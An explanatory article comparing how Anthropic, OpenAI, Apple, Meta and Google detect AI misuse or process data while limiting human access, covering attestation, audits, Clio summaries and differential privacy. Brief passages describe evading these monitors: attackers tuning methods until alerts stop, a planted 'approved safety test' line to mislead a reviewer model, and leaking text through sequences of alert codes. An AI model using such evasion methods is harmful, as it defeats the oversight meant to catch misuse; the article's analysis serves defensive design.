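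This selection matters when an attack is spread across sessions that each look harmless. Suppose an attack takes five sessions, and the system must save at least two to detect a connection. If it saves each session with a probability of 20 percent, the chance of saving enough is about 26 percent. If that probability is 60 percent, the chance rises to 91 percent. OpenAI can therefore catch more attacks by setting a low threshold for saving text, but this also puts more innocent conversations in its customers' storage. Anthropic avoids this tradeoff if it keeps the full traffic, as its announcement implies.

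| | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the text | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, in its own cloud account; OpenAI keeps an index |
| Holds the keys | The customer, if it opts to use its own keys | The customer holds one that OpenAI needs, if it turns this option on |
| Runs the detection | Anthropic's software; Amazon or Google runs it on services they manage | OpenAI's software |
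| Receives the full alert | The customer | The customer; OpenAI receives the category and severity |
| Decides on enforcement | The customer decides on its own response; the announcement leaves Anthropic's powers open | OpenAI, using the category and severity |
| Hears an appeal | The announcement describes no procedure | OpenAI; the customer may share the text to support its case |

### Who acts on the alert

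The systems differ mainly in what happens after Friday's session. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". OpenAI says it receives a signal showing the type of activity and can use it to decide whether enforcement is necessary. OpenAI's staff see the conversations only if the insurer chooses to share them, for example to appeal. The insurer could therefore lose access to OpenAI's models because of a flag's category and severity, before anyone at OpenAI knows what the insurer's programmer asked.

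Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, described the two approaches in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He said this in August, before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic has since moved the case to the customer too, but it's less clear what Anthropic has kept.

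Anthropic may have kept more than the announcement suggests. It writes in a help article on zero data retention that it still retains the results of its safety classifiers under such arrangements to enforce its usage policy. If that also applies to the new system, Anthropic holds something similar to OpenAI's alert, and the two designs are more alike than they appear. The article doesn't specify whether the results include patterns across sessions or only the scores for single requests.

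The split is also different when a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service. Pogorelec reports that the cloud provider then operates the safeguards and all the data stays in the provider's environment. An insurer that wanted to dispute a Safety Case for Claude bought through Bedrock would be dealing with Amazon's operation of Anthropic's safeguards, and might find it hard to learn which company was responsible for a mistake.

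### Exceptions to "no employee reads it"

Anthropic and OpenAI both make conditional promises about people reading text. Anthropic's announcement lists customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so choosing customer-owned storage may not exclude Anthropic's reviewers.

When a customer switches off what Anthropic calls "Anthropic Human Review", Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests to be answered later, and its service for running agents on the customer's behalf stops working. Anthropic lists the same two restrictions for customers with the full zero-retention version of the new system. The likely reason is that both services store text on Anthropic's servers. On the most capable models, a customer that also uses its own encryption key loses structured outputs, a feature that makes the model answer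 in a fixed format.

A more serious exception appears under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". Anthropic says that even with zero data retention, it may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems have flagged them. Read literally, this means the insurer's three sessions would stay in its own custody only until they were flagged. That is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copies after transferring the text and that its personnel cannot review it. The two-year rule more likely belongs to the older form of zero data retention, since Anthropic mentions it when describing that arrangement and the one for health data, but not when discussing the new system. However, Anthropic also counts the new system as a form of zero data retention on the same page, so a careful customer would want its contract to specify whether the rule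 applies.

OpenAI now describes three arrangements in its documentation. The first is the one in the table. In the second, "Private Retention", the text stays in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers, and no person reviews it unless the law requires review. OpenAI can move a customer to this arrangement for particular models by giving written notice.

In August, OpenAI said that the customer would control the keys to text stored on OpenAI's servers and that its personnel would have no copy. The current description of Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys. This could be an important change, because OpenAI's staff can't read the text if OpenAI has no key, whereas a rule against human review only forbids them to read it. The exception for legal requirements suggests that OpenAI has some way to read the text, though that may depend on the customer's cooperation.

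OpenAI refers readers to Appendix A of its technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for the details. It had promised the paper for September, and the reference indicates that it now exists, but the documentation gives no publication date.

The third arrangement, "Safety Retention", allows OpenAI's staff to read text. OpenAI can impose it on a specific customer, again after written notice, when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep and review whatever its classifiers flag while the customer uses the models covered. The notice gives an honest customer time to object or stop sending sensitive material, but it also gives a dishonest customer time to leave. Both companies have to report apparent child abuse images, and OpenAI keeps such images for manual review under every arrangement.

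### What the company's software can see

Even without any exceptions, the company's software reads everything it analyzes. The model must process a prompt to answer it, and the detection software must decrypt stored text to compare sessions from different days. The main criticism in the DeepLearning.AI article is that the promise to keep employees from seeing the data does not cover the company's systems. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which does not contradict the criticism.

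The protection therefore depends on what the software can send back. OpenAI's alert carries very little information. If there were 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert could take 100 forms, which is less than seven bits of information beyond the account and the time. That is too little to convey a paragraph of a merger contract. But the limit holds only if the software does what OpenAI says, and an engineer who could change the software could also change what it sends.

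Customer-owned storage gives the customer one new way to check on ordinary machine reading, which Anthropic's Access Transparency feed leaves out. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer sets up the audit logging for its own storage, so its cloud provider should be able to record each time Anthropic's software fetches a conversation. The insurer could see that the software fetched Monday's session again on Friday evening. The log would not show which version of the model read the session, under which rule, or what the model concluded about the thousands of sessions it didn't flag. It also would not cover any analysis done before the text reached the insurer's storage.

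The customer would need other evidence to establish which software handled the text, such as remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement about the program it is running. When the companies announced the two systems, neither had published the criteria it would use to decide what counts as a cyberattack, or an independent audit of its design.

According to the same article, neither company had addressed how a court might treat the copies kept under the new systems. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered the company to keep chats that were due for deletion. OpenAI said this did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their text. Under the new systems, a copy exists for up to 30 days where OpenAI's or Anthropic's software can read it, and a court might treat that differently.

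### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it found in recent months involved credentials stolen from business customers. The insurer has good reason to stop a thief who is using its programmer's account, or an agent that breaks into a database nobody asked it to open. Its staff also know things that Anthropic's reviewers could not, such as whether the programmer was on holiday.

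Review in storage the customer controls works badly if the customer is the attacker. Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organizations, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If the people behind such an operation had set up a company and obtained the new safeguards, they would receive the Safety Case. They would learn that the software had detected them, and could change their methods until the alerts stopped.

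An attacker would face some obstacles. Both companies restrict their systems to eligible customers, and the older classifiers still check single requests. An attacker also can't simply withhold the stored text and keep using the system. Anthropic's servers reject requests for Claude Fable 5 from organizations whose settings don't meet the retention requirement, and OpenAI requires customers to keep the saved records for the full 30 days. OpenAI is in the stronger position because it receives its own alert and can close the account without the customer's agreement. It is unclear how often OpenAI could do so with confidence, since a criminal and a hired tester may trigger identical alerts.

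A less dramatic situation may be more common, such as a software company reviewing a Safety Case about its most profitable client. The employee who opens the case may have a manager who would prefer to hear that it was a false alarm. If the software company dismisses the case, the text expires after 30 days. Nobody outside the company would then know the case had existed, unless the AI company had kept its own record of the alert.

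Ordinary employees of the customer may not gain much privacy either. The new systems protect the insurer's secrets from the AI company, but they also let the employer read flagged text. If the insurer's programmer has asked Claude about his divorce between two coding tasks, he may prefer an anonymous reviewer at Anthropic to a colleague in the security department.

### Clearing a false alarm

Suppose the person asking the questions was the hired tester. Under Anthropic's system, the insurer's staff can settle the matter with a phone call. Under OpenAI's, they can also make the call and close the alert on their side, but OpenAI still has a signal labeled something like "cyber, high severity". If OpenAI suspends the account, the insurer has to show that the work was legitimate.

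OpenAI says that customers can investigate using the information in their own systems and choose to share what is relevant. That is a fair answer for the insurer, which can send the three conversations and the tester's contract. But the system is also meant for customers such as law firms, and a firm whose flagged conversations contain a client's privileged documents may have no right to share the evidence that would clear it.

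OpenAI would also need to know that the conversations it receives are the ones its software analyzed, and that the customer hasn't left out the worst one. OpenAI could check both if its index held a hash of each saved exchange. Convective's description mentions only the index and the storage reference, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI can do this.

The customer may also have trouble reading the saved records. Convective writes that with customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. If that means a record needs both keys, the customer's key alone cannot decrypt it either, and the insurer would have to rely on its own logs of what its programmer typed. Gogia seems to have meant something like this when he said that Private Safety Processing detects misuse but is not a forensic record for the business, and that OpenAI had not claimed it was one.

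Mistakes that affect many customers are the hardest to find. Suppose a badly written rule produces 20 false alarms a month at each of 500 companies. Each company's security team sees only its own 20 and closes them. OpenAI sees 10,000 alerts with the same label but, without the text, can't easily tell a bad rule from a wave of attacks. Anthropic has a related problem because it promises not to train its classifiers on customers' text. Many customers want that promise, but it prevents Anthropic from correcting a classifier in the usual way, by training it on the cases it got wrong.

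Customers could help without revealing any text by marking each alert "real" or "false". If they marked 9,800 of 10,000 alerts "false", the company would know that the rule's precision was 2 percent and could withdraw it. Neither company's announcement includes such a channel. To check for missed cases, a customer could plant conversations with known answers and count how many the software flags. An OpenAI customer would be wise to arrange this beforehand, since the test might get its account suspended.

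Anthropic argues for leaving human review to its customers because those in regulated industries already have people with the training and clearance to do it. The customers it quotes agree. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, as saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, told Help Net Security much the same about keeping sensitive data under the company's own keys.

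These companies have large security departments, and several helped design the system, so their approval is weak evidence of how it will work elsewhere. In Gogia's view, zero data retention only moves the burden of investigation to the customer. Wells Fargo can carry that burden, but a software firm with 12 employees may have nobody whose job is to open a Safety Case, and Anthropic's design doesn't require anyone else to read the conversation.

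## How Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows which software handled the data

A customer that keeps flagged conversations in its own storage can see when the AI company's software fetched one, but not which program read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the most fully documented attempt to let outsiders check which program handled the data. PCC runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac, such as summarizing an email or drafting a reply, and is not a system for reviewing misuse.

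With both Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and a reviewer model, the server has to decrypt text before a model can work on it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical account from 2024, describes two risks that follow in an ordinary cloud service. Outsiders cannot verify a promise not to log users' data, and an engineer who backs up a server during an outage may accidentally copy that data.

*Confidential computing* refers to hardware techniques that protect data while a program is using it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as encrypting data in memory during processing. Typically, the processor runs the program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't look into. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement identifying the software in that area, so someone elsewhere can check what is running. Apple's original PCC servers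 use the company's own chips and operating system for similar purposes.

### How a phone decides where to send an email

An iPhone sends data, such as a doctor's email that the user wants summarized, to a Private Cloud Compute (PCC) server only if the server has a valid certificate. Each PCC server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security unit that protects secret keys from copying. Before sealing a server, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data center while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys.

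When the server starts, it runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list of permitted code, and nobody can add to the list while the machine is running. The server's hardware also *measures* the code by calculating a hash of it.

The server then sends an attestation, a signed statement that contains the measurement. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the phone's test of a program B roughly as follows:

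accept B if VerifyAttestation(m(B)) succeeds and m(B) ∈ L

Here m(B) is the program's measurement and L is Apple's public log of software releases. If the server passes, the phone encrypts the email so that only servers that passed can decrypt it. A server running unlisted software can't read the email, and neither can the equipment that relays it.

The log is append-only and uses the same kind of hashing as the Merkle trees that protect access logs, so Apple can't remove a release without being detected. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. A release could therefore handle people's email for up to 90 days before the public can examine it. Even during that time, the log commits Apple to one exact version, so the company can't publish a cleaner one later.

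Apple says its engineers can't log in to a running server. It left out remote access, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, and allows only a fixed set of metrics and log messages to leave the machine. The server's storage gets new encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything written earlier unreadable. At Microsoft, a manager can approve an employee's request to read flagged text, but a PCC server has no way to grant such a request.

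Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who controls one server from targeting a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and each request carries a single-use token that shows the user is authorized without identifying them.

### What outsiders have been able to inspect

In October 2024, Apple opened PCC to any interested researcher. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the server software, with minor changes, on a Mac. Researchers can download each release, check the log and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also published the source code of some important components and offered rewards, including $100,000 for running unattested code and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks. However, the environment uses demonstration models, and someone auditing a reviewer model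 would most need to inspect the model itself.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examines the software on the user's side and reports experiments with the live service. It confirms that iPhones and Macs use the PCC protocol. It also finds that Apple has no *reproducible builds*, so outsiders can't compile the published source code and get exactly the program Apple runs. A researcher who finds nothing wrong in the source code therefore still has to study the compiled program.

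The team found several flaws in the tokens that are there to keep requests anonymous. Each device has a long-lived token that proves it may use PCC, and exchanges it for batches of single-use tokens. A single-use token contains a number that should be random, but Apple calculates it like this:

number = SHA-256(long-lived token ‖ salt)

SHA-256 is a hash function, ‖ means joining two values, and the salt is an extra value stored with the single-use token. Anyone who has both tokens and the salt can work out which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request.

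The researchers could also use a "single-use" token two to five times. When they replaced the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, the servers still accepted it, even though Apple's published source code checks that signature. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

None of these flaws exposed the text of anyone's request. The skipped signature check matters most for accountability, because anyone who read only the source code would have believed the check was active.

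Another criticism is that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys, as the security firm Trail of Bits argued in *PCC* (2024). A company that controls the signing keys could in principle sign a false statement.

Apple partly addressed this in June 2026, when it extended PCC to Google's data centers. The servers there use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for any component that could leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors. This would make it harder for one dishonest vendor to deceive the phone. But Husain and Nguyen note that users now have to trust more companies' firmware and supply chains, and Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

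### The audits of WhatsApp and Google

Meta and Google have built similar systems and given outside auditors access to their internal code. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that not even it can read the messages that its AI summarizes. The security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days testing that promise. Its *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. A second audit, by Trail of Bits, found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta resolved 16 before launch and partly addressed four more. The remaining eight were minor.

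NCC Group also spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, which handles demanding AI requests from phones. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organization could still decide to expose their data. WhatsApp's app and the iPhone check the server's attestation themselves, whereas in Google's design a central Google system checks it and the phone relies on the result. Google publishes hashes of its server software and said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. *SoK* (2025), a survey of public cloud services, found that most still require users to rely on the provider for attestation, even though the hardware is usually meant to make trust in the provider unnecessary.

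### How secure hardware fails

Several of the WhatsApp flaws would have let an attacker in while the attestation remained valid. In one case, the system loaded a configuration file after the hardware had measured the software. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a line to that file to load a program that copied every message to another server, without changing the measurement. Meta now restricts what the file can contain.

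In another case, the attestation included neither a time nor a random value from the user's phone. Someone who broke into a server once could have saved its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and received messages from users whose phones accepted it as genuine. Meta now ties each attestation to a single connection.

Even without such mistakes, the sealed area can leak information. An attacker who controls the rest of the machine can sometimes work out what a program is doing from the way it uses memory, which is one kind of *side channel*. *SNPeek*, a research tool, collects such traces from AMD's secure virtual machines, and its developers tested it on production code, including a component from the messaging service Signal. A reviewer model could leak in simpler ways. If it wrote longer explanations for violations than for dismissals, someone watching the encrypted traffic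 could guess the verdict from the length of the message.

Physical attacks are another weakness. An attacker with the right equipment can disturb a chip while it is running and extract its secrets. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered this unlikely because it requires access to the machine, custom tools and considerable expertise. Those requirements are more of an obstacle to outside criminals than to a company that runs its own servers, which already has the access and can hire the experts. Manufacturers can fix flawed firmware, and phones can reject older versions, but AMD has no way to revoke an individual chip's attestation certificate.

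### Two programs that pass the same check

Husain and Nguyen examined what attestation would not establish even if the hardware worked perfectly, focusing on Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends raw photographs to PCC to establish that they are genuine. They could not run their own software on Apple's servers, so they built a small simulation of the attestation and log checks, with two programs in the approved log. One processed a photograph and returned it. The other did the same and kept a 48-kilobyte gradient, a set of numbers that a model calculates when it learns from an example.

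Both programs passed the checks for all 27 test photographs and returned identical files. The researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph from the gradient almost without error.

The experiment is not evidence that Apple trains models on users' photographs. It assumes that whoever runs the log has approved the dishonest program, and it doesn't reproduce Apple's limits on what a server can store or send. Outsiders could also examine a real PCC program once Apple published it. But until someone has examined it, a matching hash reveals very little about what the program does. Husain and Nguyen quote an older paper by Haldar and colleagues: "Cryptography is good at certifying entities — it is not suitable for certifying behavior."

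### What attestation could prove about a reviewer

The closest precedent for an attested reviewer is probably the Output Guard in WhatsApp's system, a language model in secure hardware that checks whether each AI-written summary meets Meta's standards. It does not review users' conduct. Meta publishes hashes of the model and its instructions but shows the contents only to third parties who sign a confidentiality agreement.

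That would make sense for a misuse reviewer too, because attackers who could download the model could try disguises until one worked. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested also depositing the private files with a third party, so that Meta could later prove what had been running. They criticized Meta for using the term "inclusion proof" when its files were on a signed list rather than in an append-only log. Without such a log, a company might be able to remove an embarrassing version from the list unnoticed.

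Suppose a chatbot company ran its reviewer model this way, and the model read both evenings of the novelist's chat. The machine could sign a short record containing the verdict and hashes of the conversation, the model and the instructions. AMD's attestation has a free field where the software can put a hash of its own public key. This would link the signature to the measured software, and the software to a genuine chip. An auditor could then confirm that version 4.1 of the reviewer produced this verdict from this text, and that nobody had changed the record afterward.

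The auditor could also check that the program can send out only a code for category and severity, not a passage from the novel. The number of alerts would still matter, because a program designed to leak text could spell it out in a series of codes. With 100 possible codes, sending a 100-character sentence at eight bits per character would take about 120 alerts.

The chatbot has to read the novelist's messages before the reviewer does. If the chatbot runs on ordinary servers, the company could copy the messages at that point, even if the reviewer is attested.

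A valid signature also would not show that the reviewer judged well. The signature would be just as valid if the model mistook a crime novel for a real plot. Secure hardware also would not make the model less likely to be fooled by a planted line claiming that the chat is an "approved safety test". Bakos Lang and colleagues did not consider such prompt injection a serious risk to WhatsApp's system, because the worst result there was a bad summary. A misled reviewer could do more harm, because its verdict can close an account or hide a threat.

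But attestation can make tests of a reviewer's judgment more useful. Suppose an auditor gives the model 1,000 conversations with known answers, and it gets 940 right. Without attestation, the company could submit its best model for the test and use a cheaper one on real traffic. With attestation, the auditor can compare the hash of the tested model with the hashes in the signed records. If they match, the score applies to the model in use, to the extent that the test conversations resemble real ones.

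A company could not simply copy PCC to review flagged conversations. PCC deletes each request after answering it and tries to make one person's requests hard to link, but the reviewer needs the novelist's conversations from both evenings and must identify the account the company should act on. Dittmar and colleagues explain, however, that the long-lived token travels inside the encrypted request so that Apple could later use it against abusers, although Apple says it doesn't do so now.

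### Appeals, incidents and updates

OpenAI, the company behind Private Safety Processing, has a team working on this kind of infrastructure, led by Sai Deep Tetali. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' text. Tetali lists trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges for such designs.

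A trust boundary separates the components that can read the text from those that can't. It is fairly easy to draw around a reviewer model that receives one conversation and returns a code. It is harder to draw around a reviewer agent, because the agent's web searches and database queries cross it. The company would have to attest the search and database services too, or do without them.

Appeals are difficult if the machine has deleted the conversation, because the novelist would have to supply his own copy. The same model might well repeat the mistake, so a person would probably have to read the chat. The novelist would then lose the privacy the system was built to give him, though he could at least decide whether an appeal was worth that loss.

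The company would have a similar problem investigating incidents. If the reviewer suddenly flagged far more people than usual, engineers could not read the conversations to find out why. They would have to reproduce the fault with invented chats or ask users to share real ones. The Google audit illustrates how hard it is to close off every route to users' data. Google had switched off the memory copies that programs normally save when they crash, but Anderson and colleagues found that developers could still see error messages, which might contain private data. Google replied that its software removes users' data from those messages.

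Software updates make auditing harder. A company that discovers a new form of misuse may want to change its reviewer's instructions the same day. Every change produces a new hash and log entry, and may make earlier test results out of date. If an audit takes two weeks and the company changes the instructions every week, the auditors never finish testing a version while it is still in use. Separate hashes for the model and the instructions, as at WhatsApp, at least show which of the two has changed. The company also has to make old versions expire. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that WhatsApp's system originally had no expiry date for old versions, so an attacker could have kept using one with known security flaws indefinitely.

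## Anthropic's Clio and Insights, and what summaries can leak

Attestation can establish which program read a conversation, but the company still has to decide how much of what the program learned should reach people. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing passes on a category and a severity. With Anthropic's Clio, a model reads a large batch of conversations, and people see short written descriptions of groups of similar ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presented the system as a way to learn how people use Claude without staff reading their chats. Anthropic also uses it to look for misuse, and now calls it Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026).

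### From conversations to groups

A research run has six steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
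3. A standard algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups, or clusters.
4. The software drops groups that contain too few accounts or too few conversations.
5. A larger model reads a sample of 50 answers from each group, and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence description.
6. A model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that contain private information.

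The whole process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. They also tested the steps separately and together:

| What they tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of single conversations | 200 conversations, half of them flagged | 96% accurate |
| Ratings of how concerning a conversation is | The same 200 | Correlation of 0.84 with human ratings |
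| Names of groups | 183 groups | 99% accurate for ordinary conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
| Assignment to groups | 5,904 assignments | About 3% did not clearly belong |
| Names of higher-level groups | 183 groups | 97% accurate |
| Whole process, ordinary topics | 19,476 invented conversations | 94% in the right category |
| Whole process, harmful topics | 19,488 invented conversations | 84% in the right category |
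| Privacy check by a model | 1,237 examples | 98% accurate |

The 84 percent is probably the most relevant of these results for misuse review. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which also made the invented conversations worse, and partly to overlapping categories. The test only measured whether a conversation ended up under the right broad topic, which is easier than judging whether it broke a rule.

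Most of the wrong summaries were of long conversations that covered several topics. The model left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A summary of the novelist's chat could therefore mention the bomb without mentioning the novel.

The team had a model score the privacy of 5,000 real conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions. These figures depend on what the model counted as private.

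### Tracing a group back to accounts

In safety work, Anthropic can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. Tamkin and colleagues write that safety runs skip the minimum group sizes and the privacy check because these runs are meant to find particular users and act against them. On its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises anonymized and aggregated results when it uses Clio for research or to study overall use of its products.

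A minimum group size would remove anything that only one or two people do, which is what many safety searches are meant to find. Even without a minimum, Clio is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It did find a large group of requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them.

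Anthropic limits access to the results of safety runs to a small number of authorized staff. Designated members of its Trust and Safety team can then use a secure environment to open the conversations behind a suspicious group. As of 2024, the company took no automated action based on Clio's groups alone. These controls are sensible, but Anthropic operates all of them.

Clio can also help check other automated reviewers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers often wrongly flagged people seeking help with résumés, programmers asking about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They missed many translations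 of sexually explicit text. The classifiers are also versions of Claude, and the comparison treated the rating model's judgments as correct, so it could not reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

### What outside researchers received in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design studies of real Claude conversations (Anthropic, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). Each of the three studies covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. All the conversations came from consumer accounts, and METR's sample of coding sessions included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

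The research teams wrote the questions, tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and sent them to Anthropic. Claude then answered the questions for every conversation in the sample. The teams never saw those conversations or queried them directly. They received the names and descriptions of the resulting groups of conversations, the size of each group, and counts of the answers to multiple-choice questions. Anthropic later published the same data.

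The software dropped groups below the minimum size or merged them with others. Anthropic's staff then read every remaining group name and description before releasing it. They removed or edited 1.9 percent of the groups for Stanford, 3.3 percent for Oxford and 1.8 percent for METR. The Oxford figure excludes one question that Anthropic withdrew because its wording had probably produced misleading groups. The affected groups covered between 3 and 4.3 percent of the conversations in each study. Staff shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld details of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and they gave the researchers a brief reason for each change.

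Anthropic also passes grouped data about misuse to its Safeguards team. The team could presumably start a safety run to look for the same pattern and trace it to accounts, although Anthropic does not describe doing so in the pilot.

Anthropic warned the researchers that group names can make conversations sound worse than they were. The instructions for naming groups slightly favor names that clearly describe harm, and Claude tends to find a problem when someone asks it to look for one. For example, ordinary legal guidance might be named "uncredentialed legal advice". If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will name a fault every time. A reviewer model that has to state which rule a user broke also needs to be able to answer "none".

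The published accuracy figures don't show how common this problem is. Anthropic notes that it measured accuracy only on questions about a conversation's topic, not on questions about Claude's behavior or the user's emotions. The researchers couldn't check for themselves because they had no access to the conversations.

### How a summary without names can identify someone

Suppose the novelist with the courthouse question also teaches chemistry, and a model summarizes another of his chats: "A chemistry teacher in a small coastal town, who has published two crime novels, asked how to tell his wife that he has lost his job." The summary doesn't name him, but its details can identify him in combination, even if many people share each one. If the town has four chemistry teachers and only one of them writes novels, neighbors who read it will know who he is and that he has lost his job.

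A minimum group size protects him only if the group's description stays general. If the model describes a group of 60 people and mentions the two crime novels, a reader could still identify him. A description can also expose the whole group. "Teachers at a coastal school planning a strike" identifies no individual, but the head teacher would learn something about all of them.

Numbers can also leak information. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a group has 100 conversations, of which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. The system suppresses the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone can work out from the other two that it contains one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organization.

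*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) measured how much private information leaked from a local copy of Clio, using public chats mixed with 100 invented medical ones. It first examined the summaries of single conversations, without attacking the system. Summaries by Claude 3 Haiku, the model in Anthropic's original version, revealed the patient's disease in 49 percent of the medical chats, the gender in 53 percent and the age in 22 percent. Clio's instructions forbid identifying information and list names, locations and phone numbers as examples, but they don't mention illnesses. A summary of a medical chat would also be of little use to a researcher if it left out the illness.

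The team then tested an attack by an outsider who already knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the outsider named the right disease for 39 percent of the patients, compared with 22 percent when guessing from the known facts alone. When the outsider answered only if the system had revealed a disease, they named one for 17 percent of the patients and were right every time. Larger batches of conversations gave better protection. Among 100,000 chats, an outsider who knew five symptoms could name the disease for only 2 percent of the patients, though those answers were still always right.

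In this experiment across four families of models, the privacy check did not reject any of the 163 group descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them full marks. The check was 98 percent accurate in Anthropic's test, but that test used descriptions with invented details such as names, addresses and financial information. In the later experiment, the model's reasoning described age and gender as common facts and the illnesses as generic. The check seems to have detected identifiers well but missed combinations of ordinary facts that together point to one person.

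Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London test the data from the 2026 studies. They spent two weeks trying to identify users from the group descriptions and failed, although they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result.

The two tests do not contradict each other, because the Imperial team worked only from published results and did not try to influence the system. Anthropic thinks an attacker could influence the system, but that doing so would be far too difficult for the likely reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that users' privacy then depends on the attack staying impractical. Neither test examined safety runs, in which authorized staff see results without the minimum group sizes or the privacy check.

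### Differential privacy in one count

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to chatbot conversations. Take two collections of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

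Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The parameter δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and is zero in the following example.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many conversations from the coastal town were about losing a job. The true count is 41 with the novelist's conversation and 40 without it. If the company publishes "41", a neighbor who already knows about the other 40 will learn that the novelist's conversation was included.

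The company can instead add a random whole number k, positive or negative, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). Suppose it publishes 43. If the novelist's conversation was included, the random number was 2, and if not, it was 3. A 2 is e^ε times as likely as a 3, which is 1.105 times when ε = 0.1. A neighbor who had thought there was a 50 percent chance that the conversation was included would now put it at 52.5 percent, and no other published number could raise that estimate further. With ε = 1, the limit would be 73 percent.

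The random number makes the count less accurate. With ε = 0.1, it typically shifts the count by about 14, which makes a count of 41 nearly useless but hardly affects a count of 41,000. Counts of rare events, such as dangerous conversations, are therefore the least reliable.

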